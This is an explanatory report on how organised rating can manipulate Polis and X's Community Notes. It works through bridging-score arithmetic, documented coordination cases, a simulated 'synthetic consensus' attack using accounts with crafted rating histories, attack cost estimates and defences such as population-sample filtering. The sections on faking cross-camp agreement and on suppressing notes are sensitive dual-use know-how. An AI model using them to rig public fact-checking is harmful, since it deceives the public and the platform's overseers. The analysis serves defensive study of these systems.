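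Organisers deliberately invited interested parties, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach people of different regions and genders. In *Sorting a Public?*, a day-by-day study of the consultation, Moats and Tseng count 1,737 people who cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements. According to Small and colleagues, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained after moderation and the seven-vote minimum. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive.

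The groups changed quickly. Moats and Tseng found four on 15 July, three the next day and two the day after that, roughly for and against Uber. A Polis data scientist had recomputed the groups for them, so these may differ from the groups participants saw at the time. The group that favoured regulating or suspending Uber seemed larger on the third day, but the pro-Uber group was larger by the end. Mobilisation could explain this change, but so could advertising or an ordinary difference between early and late arrivals.

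The timestamps that Moats and Tseng reproduce include eleven statements submitted within 48 minutes on the second day. All of them criticised Uber, demanded stricter rules or attacked the government for letting it operate. They could have come from a campaign or from one determined person, but at least one was probably a moderator's shorter version of the others. The moderator deleted four of the eleven, possibly for being too long. The probable rewording, which also suggested that citizens needn't be consulted at all, received more negative votes than any other statement.

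Moats and Tseng mention some signs that advanced users knew how to work the algorithm to their advantage, but they don't report any organised brigading of the Uber vote.

An online bloc could not have decided the outcome alone. The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August with Uber, ministries and taxi groups, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Tseng (2022) spent three months observing inside the digital ministry's office and reports in *Algorithmic empowerment* that moderators and policymakers discarded controversial views later in the process. This second stage can remove the effects of an attack, but also the views of a real minority.

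Tseng also studied Decide Madrid, a city platform that ranked proposals mainly by their number of supporters. Well-connected groups gained an advantage by mobilising votes through Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp, while issues affecting immigrants and refugees lost out. The comparison is consistent with the argument for bridging, though the two platforms differed in much more than their scoring rules.

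### Known abuse and the defences against it

Documented abuse of Polis is rare. Gelauff collected 271 conversations and excluded two over concerns about vote integrity. This count would miss manipulation that left no visible traces, so it is a poor guide to how often people try to manipulate Polis.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says there are several ways to game the system and that many are "trivial to detect in the underlying data". It does not list them, to avoid speeding up an arms race, and gives no test results. Identical voting records from dozens of new accounts would be easy to spot. But trade union members who all follow the same leaflet could produce similar records, and a convener would have to decide whether their votes count as an attack.

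The page does not count a large turnout from one camp as gaming. The worked example partly supports this, since a hundred extra supporters in one group added only about 0.06 to the score. But if the other camp stays away, Polis cannot measure agreement between the two camps. Aufstehen, a left-wing movement in Germany, used Polis to ask its early supporters what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 people took part. Polis would still have divided them into at least two groups, but a consensus between those groups shows only what Aufstehen's supporters had in common.

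Most of the defences therefore concern who can vote. Conveners can issue single-use links, which keep participants anonymous but limit each invited person to one account, or they can link votes to people they already know. Both methods make Sybil accounts much harder to create, but real people can still vote as a bloc. Recruiting a sample makes blocs harder to assemble, and the AI company Anthropic did this when it used Polis to draft principles for a model. Gelauff recommends that conveners clean the data and run their own analysis after voting closes. They could then check whether a statement's score depends on one small group or on the number of groups chosen for the analysis.

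No researchers seem to have attacked a Polis conversation in a controlled study and measured the effect. The arithmetic shows that a small bloc could gain a veto, but not how often clustering in real conversations would give it one.

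## Why is bridging harder to brigade than a vote count, and where does the argument stop?

Brigading works on a vote count because every extra vote moves the total by the same amount, whoever casts it. Under a bridging rule, a vote's effect depends on who casts it and who else has voted the same way. Members of a camp on Community Notes have tended to rate alike, so the model predicts they will like a note that suits their side. Most of the support that matches this prediction goes into the note's slant term, which Selvam and colleagues write "absorbs that coalition's support", even if the coalition is large and unanimous.

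X's heavier penalty on the bridging score strengthens the effect, because it leads the model to attribute ambiguous support to shared position.

### Adding supporters from one camp

Suppose 90 raters at position 0.5 rate a note "Helpful" and 10 raters at −0.5 rate it "Not Helpful", giving it a 90% vote share. The line through these ratings rises from 0 at position −0.5 to 1 at position 0.5, so its value at position zero is 0.5. Part of that 0.5 reflects how people rate notes in general. Selvam and colleagues put μ and the average rater's leniency at 0.17 each, for a combined baseline of 0.34. Subtracting the baseline leaves a bridging score of about 0.16, below the 0.40 needed for display.

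The 90-to-10 ratio doesn't affect this calculation, so 900 supporters would produce the same line. The penalties change the result only slightly. With a weight of 8.97 on the score and a fifth of that on the slant, the note scores 0.19 with 90 supporters and 0.20 with 900. But if seven of the ten opponents changed their minds, the score would rise to 0.43 and the slant would fall to 0.39, so the note would meet both conditions.

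The table shows how much one more "Helpful" rating would add to the original score of 0.19. In a vote count, the new rater's position would make no difference.

| Position of the new rater | Increase in bridging score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (larger camp) | 0.0001 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.009 |
| −0.5 (smaller camp) | 0.031 |

In all these figures, every rater has average leniency, and raters' positions and leniency stay fixed. X's hourly refit would also adjust these values, usually by small amounts.

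Polis gets a similar effect by multiplying the groups' approval rates. Blair and colleagues give the example of 60 supporters in a population with groups of 70 and 30. If 42 supporters come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, in proportion to group size, the product of the two approval rates is 0.36. If 30 come from each group, it rises to 0.43. An organiser who can recruit only from the larger group therefore gains less from each recruit.

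### When only one camp rates

The argument is weaker if the ten opponents never rate the note. With every rater at the same position, many different lines fit the ratings equally well, and the penalties decide between them. If everyone in a camp at position *x* rates the note "Helpful", the score approaches a cap as the camp grows:

cap = 0.66 / (1 + 5*x*²)

The 0.66 is a "Helpful" rating minus the baseline, and the 5 is the ratio of the two penalties. For a camp at 0.5, the cap is 0.29, which is below the threshold, so the note fails however many people join. For a camp at 0.2, the cap is 0.55, which is above the threshold.

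The slant condition excludes only some of these notes. For a camp at 0.2, the slant happens to equal the score, so a note rated by a very large camp would exceed the slant limit of 0.5. But with 20 to 74 raters, both numbers fall between 0.40 and 0.50, and the note meets both conditions without any ratings from the other side.

The cap also depends on everyone in the camp holding exactly the same position. If 200 people rate the note "Helpful", half of them at 0.4 and half at 0.6, the best line is nearly flat because the two halves agree, and the score is just above 0.40 with a slant of 0.48. Such unanimity is probably rare for a partisan note, since people nearer the centre tend to be less keen. If one in ten of the raters at 0.4 said "Not Helpful", the score would be only 0.29. Here the protection comes from dissent within the camp, which an organised brigade could avoid.

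X therefore needs a separate check for support on both sides. Selvam and colleagues describe one that requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from raters with positive positions and four from raters with negative ones. It would stop all the one-sided notes above, but an attacker who can place accounts on both sides could pass it with only four accounts on each. The check may also not cover every route to publication, since Laprevotte found that 2.2% of published notes had fewer than three ratings from one side.

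### Why new accounts carry weight

The model treats new raters as neutral, so it can't attribute their support to a shared position. Goyal and colleagues call this treatment both a vulnerability and a strength, since without it the positions of people with few ratings would be mostly noise.

At position zero, the cap is the full 0.66, and 14 unanimous raters are enough to bring a note to 0.40 if nobody else has rated it. Goyal and colleagues say that apparently neutral raters affect a note most. That isn't always true once the slant can change as well. In the 90-to-10 example, the note would need 41 neutral supporters to reach 0.40 but only 13 supporters at −0.5. Either kind of supporter still raises the score far more than another member of the larger camp would.

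X's rater filter limits this in the Core model, so some of the resistance to manipulation that people might credit to bridging comes from the filter. But a contributor can build the record needed to pass the filter without revealing a position. The model estimates a contributor's position only from ratings of notes that have a slant, so an account can rate hundreds of uncontroversial notes and keep an estimated position near zero.

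### What the argument takes for granted

The argument depends on rater positions reflecting sincere past ratings. Selvam and colleagues point out that an account's rating history determines its position, so someone who controls the history can choose the position. The 13 accounts at −0.5 only need to have rated as if they held that camp's views, which Selvam and colleagues arranged in simulation. An attacker can shape an account's leniency in the same way, since a "Helpful" rating counts for more from an account that has usually been harsh.

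Other bridging scores depend on the same assumption. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals infer disagreement from votes alone and can't distinguish strategic voting from ideological distance.

The argument also assumes that one axis captures the disagreement over the note. Suppose 100 people rate a note defending a singer. Eighty are fans who rate it "Helpful" out of loyalty, and the other 20 rate it "Not Helpful". Half of each group is at 0.5 on the political axis and half is at −0.5. The note scores 0.42 with a slant of zero and passes, even though only the fans like it. The model treats the fans as a broad coalition because its axis doesn't capture the division between them and everyone else. Brigading by the fans would then work much as it does on a vote count.

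A second axis might separate the fans from the rest, but it could also make the system worse. Selvam and colleagues warn that an algorithm with more dimensions might start to bridge differences in writing style, tone or taste in humour. It would then count support from both people who like jokes and people who don't as diverse agreement.

Finally, the argument assumes that the camps don't trade votes. Suppose each camp has a note that it wants displayed and the other dislikes, and the two agree to rate both notes "Helpful". All the accounts are real and their positions are accurate, yet both notes pass without persuading anyone. Frequent trades would become less effective, because the model would learn that the two camps often agree and move their positions closer together, but occasional trades would barely affect the positions. A camp with a secure majority doesn't need such a deal under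 majority rule, whereas under bridging each camp needs the other's support.

### Honest ratings are not always the best strategy

Resisting large numbers of votes is different from making honesty each voter's best strategy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when voters may rank the options in any order. If at least three options can win and there is no dictator (a voter whose favourite among those options always wins), the rule is not strategyproof, meaning that in some situation a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

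The median of a set of numbers doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is strategyproof only when preferences are restricted so that everyone prefers results closer to their own ideal. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a related impossibility for rules that produce a whole ranking. Polis also produces a ranking, but from agree and disagree votes, so results about ranked ballots don't apply to it directly.

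The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not show that Community Notes must be manipulable, because contributors submit ratings instead of rankings and each note has only two outcomes that matter to the public, shown or not shown. With two outcomes, an ordinary vote count is strategyproof, since someone who wants the note shown can never do better than voting for it. A broader theorem of Gibbard's covers any kind of ballot. It would apply if contributors cared about which combination of notes appeared, because there would then be more than two outcomes.

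Community Notes is not strategyproof even for a single note, because the way it fits the line sometimes lets a rater gain by rating dishonestly. Its bridging model is harder to flood than a vote count, but a vote count gives voters no reason to lie about a yes-or-no decision.

### Ratings that have the opposite effect

The Community Notes model isn't monotonic, meaning it doesn't guarantee that a "Helpful" rating raises a note's score and a "Not Helpful" rating lowers it.

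Suppose 50 raters at −0.5 all rate a note "Helpful", which gives it a score of 0.27. Then some raters at −1, further out on the same side, rate it too.

| New ratings from position −1 | Score if they are "Helpful" | Score if they are "Not Helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Three "Not Helpful" ratings lift the note above 0.40 and bring its slant within the limit. The raters at −1 dislike the note and those at −0.5 like it, so the new ratings tilt the line upwards to the right, which raises its value at position zero. If the three raters actually like the note, rating it "Not Helpful" helps it more than rating it honestly would.

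Selvam and colleagues show that this reversal requires the existing raters to cluster tightly on one side of zero and the new rater to be further out on that side. They expect such cases to be rare. The minimum of four "Helpful" ratings from each side would also keep this note off the post, since nobody on the right has rated it.

A supporting rating can also lower a score. Take a note with 20 ratings and a mean residual of 0.58, so that its score is 11.6 / 28.97, or just over 0.40. A new rater at position 0.5 has a leniency of 0.5, which means they like almost everything, and the note has a slant of 0.2 in their direction. Their "Helpful" rating leaves a residual of only

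1 − 0.17 − 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.23

With the slant held fixed, the new score is 11.83 / 29.97, or 0.395, so the note no longer qualifies. The model had predicted a rating of about 1.17 from this person, but the scale stops at 1, so even their full approval falls short of the prediction and counts as mild evidence against the note. Laprevotte shows that any supporting rating with a residual below 0.40 counts against a note close to the threshold.

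This second reversal gives raters less reason to lie, because a "Not Helpful" rating from the same person would lower the score further. That person would do best not to rate the note. The reversal also matters more before publication than after, since a note that X has already displayed must in some cases fall below 0.39, rather than 0.40, to lose its status.

Not all bridging rules produce these reversals. As long as its opinion groups stay fixed, Polis's score for a statement always rises when someone agrees with it and falls when someone disagrees, because each group's approval rate does the same. This is no longer guaranteed if new votes change the groups.

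### Why blocking is easier than promoting

A note needs support from both camps to appear, so opposition in one camp can be enough to stop it. In the 90-to-10 example, suppose six of the ten raters in the smaller camp now like the note and four don't. Its vote share is 96%, but its bridging score is 0.398, just short of the threshold. With a fifth opponent, the score is 0.36, and no number of extra supporters at 0.5 could raise it above 0.38. The same property that makes a large camp's support count for little on its own also lets a few members of a small camp block a note.

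The line treats support and opposition alike, but suppressing a note is easier than getting one displayed because of the thresholds and what X does with notes that score between them. When two camps at equal distances from zero are completely opposed, the unpenalised score is 0.16, whichever camp is in favour. X displays a note at 0.40, which is 0.24 higher. Selvam and colleagues put the threshold for "Not Helpful" status at −0.05, which is 0.21 lower. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* reports −0.08, which would make the two distances equal. Getting a divisive note given "Not Helpful" status is therefore about as hard as getting it displayed. But X doesn't display notes between the thresholds either, so an attacker who wants to suppress a note only has to keep its score in that range.

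Laprevotte's tests on X's scoring suggest that this difference is large in practice. One established account could suppress 24.4% of targeted notes, while five accounts could promote only 4.0%. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also found in simulations that a small minority of raters could suppress helpful notes.

The designers accept that disagreement will keep some notes hidden. In their 2024 interview, Baxter said that if raters who have disagreed in the past can't find a note they agree on, no note appears. He suggested that a hidden note might not have changed many minds anyway, and that someone could perhaps write a better one.

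The 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles is a difficult case for that view. One account alleged election fraud, using the figure "0/24,000", in a post that received 4.6 million views. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI note writers submitted more than 50 notes explaining that the claim was false. None reached the required agreement, though not for lack of ratings. DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can become a veto on a basic fact-check. This can happen without a brigade, because people who sincerely believe the claim can cast the same "Not Helpful" ratings as people who have agreed to suppress the correction.

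## What do live systems show about organised rating?

Data from live systems provide useful evidence about who rates, which notes appear and how good those notes are. They rarely show whether a particular vote was organised, because sincere and coordinated ratings can look alike.

### The Birdwatch evaluation

Twitter carried out the first evaluation itself. Wojcik and all seven co-authors worked there, although a researcher who hadn't directly developed the algorithm analysed it. They tested whether the notes the algorithm selected corrected misunderstandings and whether people in both US parties found them helpful.

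Two surveys covered Twitter users who weren't Birdwatch contributors, 7,387 in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022. Each respondent saw a tweet that a contributor had annotated with a note. One random group saw only the tweet and another also saw the note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and rated how helpful the note was.

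The December survey compared bridging by matrix factorization with the pilot's original 84% rule. People who saw a note selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% less likely for notes that passed the original rule. People also found the bridging notes more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

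These figures probably overstate the benefit of bridging a little. Twitter used the December survey to choose between several algorithms, and the top performer in such a comparison has usually had some luck. In April the team tested only the chosen algorithm and found a reduction of about 26%. The April survey also included notes that scored too low to be displayed, which could explain part of the difference. Both surveys had thousands of respondents but few notes, 38 in December and 46 in April.

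The notes changed Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs by similar amounts, with no statistically significant difference. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In a separate experiment during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets.

The evaluation is good evidence that bridging chose better notes than a supermajority vote did, but it did not test resistance to organised rating. Wojcik and colleagues wrote that an analysis of manipulation was "beyond the scope of this paper". Organised groups also had little to gain from manipulating Birdwatch at the time, because only 7,544 people rated notes in its first 45 weeks and most Twitter users couldn't see the results.

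### Who rates, and what they choose to rate

Contributors mostly rate notes on posts they come across while using the platform. In the pilot, people who followed a tweet's author were significantly more likely to rate notes on that tweet, according to Wojcik and colleagues. A note on a politician's tweet may therefore attract ratings from many of the politician's followers.

Contributors also choose which of the posts they see to act on. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), a study of the pilot by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand, found that contributors tended to rate content from the opposing political side and leave content from their own side alone. Even so, when professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, at least one checker agreed in 86% of cases, according to MIT Sloan. Requiring agreement from only one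 checker is a lenient test, and the result concerns the contributors' choice of tweets rather than the algorithm's choice of notes. Martel concluded that partisanship is a good incentive to check facts.

Partisan selection makes brigades harder to recognise. If a post is popular with one camp and infuriates the other, its notes can attract a surge of one-sided ratings that nobody organised. X already treats a burst of ratings as one sign that a note may not keep its status.

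A small number of people do much of the rating. In the Birdwatch pilot, the median rater had rated only eight notes, but a few very active raters pulled the average up to 21. Note writing is now even more concentrated. Indicator, an investigative news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

X reported about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025, but many may be inactive. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) found that the number of active contributors and the volume of ratings had been roughly flat for two years. An organised group has more influence when few other people rate the same note, so the number of active raters matters more than the number who have signed up.

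### Reported and alleged coordination

In October 2023, *Wired* spoke to contributors who criticised Community Notes, one of whom called it "prone to manipulation". Techdirt's *Community Notes Is A Useful Tool For Some Things* (2023) summarised the report as finding that one person could easily set up several accounts with access to the programme and use them to manipulate support for a position. However, those accounts could change a note's status only if their ratings counted.

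Some attempts to organise ratings happen in public. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* describes an influential user whose misleading financial claims received a note citing credible sources. The user called the note a lie and asked followers to "rate it accordingly". This was attempted brigading, but it could have worked only if enough of those followers were contributors whose ratings counted. ActiveFence sells services against online abuse, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat.

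The best-documented case comes from the UK's 2024 general election. Indicator identified five accounts that tried to protect 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which argue that a post isn't misleading, sometimes with identical text. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

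Most of this behaviour would be unremarkable by itself. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) explains that some contributors write notes defending a post to counter someone else's critical note. Five committed Conservatives with no contact might also vote down nearly every note on their party's tweets. The identical text is harder to explain unless they copied each other, they worked together, or one person ran several of the accounts. The case for coordination is fairly strong, but Indicator could not establish who was behind it.

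It is less certain that the five accounts caused notes to disappear. Indicator found that the tweets lost visible notes at a higher rate than usual. But notes on a party leader's tweets during an election are more contentious than most, so they would probably lose their status more often anyway.

Still, five accounts could push a typical published note's bridging score below the 0.40 threshold. Among the notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026, the median number of ratings was 57, and the median bridging score in Laprevotte's reconstruction was 0.416. If a note had exactly those figures and no slant, five more "Not Helpful" ratings from raters with average leniency would lower its score to about 0.36, provided all five counted.

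Indicator also reports that the group failed to remove some notes and that some of its arguments were correct. A coordinated campaign can remove bad notes as well as good ones, so the number of notes a group removes doesn't measure the harm it does.

Indicator thinks this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. X evidently expects others, since it has added components to deal with what Selvam and colleagues call "contributor brigades".

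### Accuracy, trust and resharing

If organised groups had taken over Community Notes to promote false notes, outside checks should find many inaccurate ones, but the results so far are reassuring. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) had medical professionals review 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. According to Laprevotte, the reviewers judged 98% of the notes accurate. They rated only about half of the cited sources as high quality.

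False notes are sometimes published. In October 2023, a published note wrongly said that a video of Hamas violence shared by Donald Trump Jr. was a year old. The video came from the conflict that had just begun, and a later note corrected the mistake. Notes that give a video's true date and origin tend to win support from both camps, and a false note of the same kind can evidently win it too. That could happen without organised rating if raters on both sides find the claim plausible and don't check it.

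An audit of published notes also can't detect suppression. Suppose contributors propose 20 accurate notes and a brigade blocks 10 of them. An auditor who checks the 10 published notes will find them all accurate.

Population-sampled ratings are a more direct check for organised promotion, because X chooses the raters at random and the members of a group can't all decide to rate the same note this way. Laprevotte looked at published notes with at least three such ratings. Of the responses that were either "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", 90.8% were "Helpful". Widespread promotion of notes that most contributors dislike should have produced a much lower figure. A few attacks could still have succeeded without changing the average much, and an organisation with many accounts would receive some of the random requests.

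Readers' trust in notes is weaker evidence. Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), cited by Laprevotte, found that readers trust notes more than misinformation flags without an explanation. If one party's supporters had captured the system, the other party's supporters would presumably trust it less. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the Birdwatch surveys existed when the programme was still small, so a gap today would not by itself be a sign of capture.

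The effect of notes on resharing indicates how much an attacker might gain. Laprevotte cites studies by teams led by Yuwei Chuai, Thomas Renault and Isaac Slaughter, who found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a post has already had 80% of its reshares, a note that halves the remaining reshares prevents only about 10% of the total. This may be why Chuai and colleagues found in another study that the programme's rollout had only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation.

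Delaying a note can therefore be almost as useful to an attacker as suppressing it. A group that keeps a note below the threshold for a day may achieve most of what it wanted, even if the note then appears and stays up. That attack would look like a failure in records of notes' final statuses.

### How few notes appear, and how late

Most proposed notes never appear.

| System and period | Notes proposed | Share shown |
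|---|---|---|
| X, in Selvam and colleagues' data | 1.85 million | About 8% |
| X, November 2025 to August 2026 | 857,256 | 10.7% (91,670 notes) |
| Meta, as reported in 2026 | Not given | About 6% |

The share of posts that end up with a visible note is also low. De and colleagues (2024), cited by Laprevotte, found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. Visible notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, which Laprevotte also cites.

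A low publication rate is partly deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalties to avoid showing bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones, because they thought publishing low-quality notes would put the community and Twitter's reputation at risk. A system this cautious would leave many notes unpublished even without attackers.

Organised blocking and a shortage of good notes can produce the same publication rate. Suppose contributors propose 100 notes and X shows 11. Perhaps only 11 were good enough, or perhaps 20 were and organised opponents blocked nine. To tell the two situations apart, someone would have to judge the unpublished notes independently and then find out why the good ones failed.

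A good note can fail without anyone opposing it. Many of the notes that Laprevotte found just short of the threshold had stopped receiving ratings from contributors whose ratings count. Differences between the rates in the table are also a poor measure of attacks, because X changed how notes qualify when it began using its Gaussian scorer at the start of the later period, and Meta hasn't published its thresholds.

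Blocking notes can also reduce how many notes people write in future. According to Laprevotte, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* found that people whose first note was published were far more likely to contribute again. A group that blocks newcomers' notes might therefore drive some newcomers away.

### Why undetected manipulation leaves no clear trace

Elon Musk, who owns X, argued in December 2024 that because the code and data are public, "any manipulation would show up like a neon sore thumb". Two months later, after notes had contradicted some of his claims, he said that governments and legacy media were increasingly gaming the system. He gave no evidence, although if his earlier argument was right, the manipulation should have been visible in the public data.

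The data record each contributor's ratings but not private messages or motives. A brigade can be detected only if its ratings form a pattern that independent raters would be unlikely to produce, and an attack on a single note may not form one. A typical published note with 57 ratings has about four that are "Not Helpful". Five hostile accounts would raise this to nine out of 62, or about 15%, which is an ordinary level of opposition for a contested note. In Laprevotte's comparison of X's decisions with those of an alternative rule, the median share of "Not Helpful" ratings was also 15% among the 22,596 notes that only X published.

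The British accounts were noticed because the same five appeared on dozens of tweets from one party, sometimes with the same text. A larger group could make this pattern harder to spot by taking turns, writing its own notes and rating many unrelated ones. Known cases are therefore probably the careless ones, and their small number is weak evidence of how common manipulation is.

A larger campaign might be visible in the total number of notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* simulated coordinated raters who targeted notes with one kind of bias, and fewer of those notes appeared. But the same decline could happen on X because contributors on that side had started writing weaker notes or had fewer misleading posts to correct.

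Comparing population-sampled ratings with the ratings that contributors chose to give might help detect organised rating. If randomly chosen contributors liked a note and the volunteers rejected it, a brigade could be the cause, but so could the ordinary partisan selection that Allen, Martel and Rand found, which also makes volunteers harsher than a random sample on notes from the other side. An investigator would still need evidence like the duplicated text in the British case to tell the two apart.

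## Can a few accounts fake agreement across camps?

A few accounts can fake agreement across camps on the core Community Notes model if the note they want to promote already scores fairly well. Selvam and colleagues showed this in a July 2026 paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They call the effect "synthetic consensus", meaning that the algorithm mistakes support from coordinated accounts for agreement between camps. They used X's own ratings but ran all the experiments as simulations, without manipulating notes on the live platform.

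### Why the algorithm can be fooled

The model infers positions only from past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories, and the model will place them in different camps. If all of them then rate the same note "Helpful", the ratings look just like those of real opponents who happen to agree. This weakness comes from the method itself rather than a software bug, so X can't simply patch it.

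To test whether accounts can feign positions, Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts with target positions spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, a range that covers most real raters. After each account had rated 100 existing notes, the model placed the accounts between about −0.4 and 0.4. The accounts could therefore pass as members of either camp, but not as its most extreme members.

Baxter and colleagues had seen a safeguard against such faking, because people who rate against their own views help promote notes they dislike. This deters a sincere partisan more than it deters someone who controls many accounts. The simulated accounts rated randomly chosen notes, most of which an attacker would not care about.

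### How many ratings it takes

The study used X's public data as of 29 January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings. About 60% were "Helpful", 37% "Not Helpful" and 3% "Somewhat Helpful".

For each note, the team estimated the smallest number of added ratings that would raise its bridging score above 0.40. Trying every combination of ratings would take too long, so they added whichever single rating raised the score most, recalculated the note's score and slant, and repeated until the score passed 0.40. They tested only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones.

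The table shows how many notes needed fewer than ten added ratings. It gives two sets of results because that count depends on which positions the fake accounts can occupy.

| Bridging score before the attack | Fake positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Fake positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (the "Not Helpful" line) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
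| Below 0.40 (the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure as "up to" 10.7%. Real raters occupy positions from −1 to 1, but the simulated accounts reached only about ±0.4, so 7.0% and 27.2% are better supported.

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so the table doesn't show how much the risk depends on the starting score. About nine in ten notes in the whole dataset scored below 0.40. If the same was true of the tested notes, roughly half of those scoring between 0.24 and 0.40 needed fewer than ten ratings, even with the narrower range of positions.

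A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the added "Helpful" ratings come from neutral accounts with average leniency, and the note's slant stays fixed. Then

ratings needed ≈ (0.40 − current score) × (ratings so far + 9) / 0.26

The 9 stands for the "ghost ratings", and the 0.26 is the 0.66 that a "Helpful" rating is worth above the baseline, minus the threshold of 0.40. A note with 30 ratings needs eight more "Helpful" ratings if its score is 0.35, 24 more if it is 0.24, and 68 more if it is −0.05. Selvam and colleagues also found in the real data that notes with lower scores or more ratings were generally harder to lift.

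A low bridging score doesn't always mean a bad note, although the abstract describes the vulnerable notes as "lower quality". Some of the notes that fake accounts could lift had too few ratings and would have passed with additional honest ratings. The notes to worry about are false ones that many people find plausible, since a note that nearly everyone rejects scores too low for a few fake accounts to get it passed.

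Laprevotte, at Harvard, separately tested a reconstruction of the core model on 10,000 notes that were still waiting for a decision. Up to ten established accounts could promote 18.3% of them, and up to 20 could promote 66.5%. The results aren't directly comparable with those of Selvam and colleagues, because the samples differ and Laprevotte's version includes some of X's extra conditions. But both studies suggest that ten well-placed accounts could promote a substantial minority of undisplayed notes if X had no further defences.

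### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues turn the number of ratings into money with a simple model of the cost of manipulating one note:

C = c_m + n_v · n_a · c_a + n_v · c_v

- c_m is the one-off cost of a statistical model that estimates how the algorithm will score notes.
- n_v is the number of added ratings the note needs.
- n_a is the number of accounts the attacker must hold for each rating that counts. It equals 1 if any account can rate any note.
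- c_a is the cost of keeping one eligible account.
- c_v is the cost of casting one rating.

They put c_m at roughly zero, because the computing would cost at most $20 and free allowances cover it. An account costs $3, the monthly price of a cheap prepaid phone plan in the US. A rating costs about $0.05, or ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings then cost

10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

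This leaves out some of the preparation. If building each account's history takes 100 ratings, as in the simulation, the labour costs about $5 per account, or $50 for ten. X also requires accounts to be six months old. Paying for ten phone plans throughout that time would add $180, for a total of about $230. But automation could make the ratings almost free, and an attacker could use the same accounts on many notes.

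None of these changes would make the attack too expensive for a political campaign, let alone a government. The estimate is more useful for comparing defences. Accounts make up nearly all of the $30.50, so forcing the attacker to hold more accounts, or more expensive ones, will raise the cost more than making each rating slower to cast.

It covers only the core model, so it doesn't estimate what it would take to get a false note displayed on X today.

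### Defences and their costs to honest users

Stricter account checks raise c_a, and X already has several. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, X said that contributors need a verified phone number and an account in good standing for at least six months, and that it admits applicants every week in a randomised process. Because admission is random, an attacker can't be sure how many of their accounts will get in, or when. X could demand older accounts or accept fewer phone carriers, but this would also exclude some honest people. Checking real identities would be stronger still. However, contributors write under automatically generated aliases to protect them from retaliation, and Selvam and colleagues think identity checks would conflict with that commitment to anonymity.

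A higher display threshold raises n_v for honest notes as well as manipulated ones. A note with a mean residual of 0.60, which needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, would need 45 to reach 0.50. Many good notes never get 45 ratings, and those that did would appear later. Puzzles that check whether a user is human would slow down honest raters too, while adding only cents to the cost of an attack.

Adding dimensions to the model might force fake accounts to look diverse in more ways. But if the extra dimensions captured tone or humour, attackers could fake agreement across those too.

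X also checks for correlated raters. According to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), X expanded these checks in May 2025, including one for whether contributors select similar posts. X can discard the suspicious ratings, or recalculate scores without them to see which notes change a lot. Of the existing defences, these checks best fit the attack, because accounts that keep supporting the same notes leave a pattern. They limit how often an attacker can reuse accounts, so a long campaign would need more of them. The checks are less useful against accounts that act together only once, and they could also catch sincere people who follow the same politicians and tend to rate the same notes.

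A related safeguard recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note needs more ratings. This safeguard, too, works only when attackers use their accounts heavily.

### How random sampling raises the cost

The attack works only if the accounts can rate the note they want to promote. Selvam and colleagues therefore developed population-sample filtering, which X has deployed. Anyone can still rate any note, but the filter calculates a second bridging score using only population-sampled ratings, which X requests through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't display the note.

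Suppose X asks a random 1% of eligible accounts about each note. An attacker with ten accounts can expect only 0.1 requests, and there is a 90% chance that X asks none of the ten. To expect ten requests, the attacker needs

10 / 0.01 = 1,000 accounts

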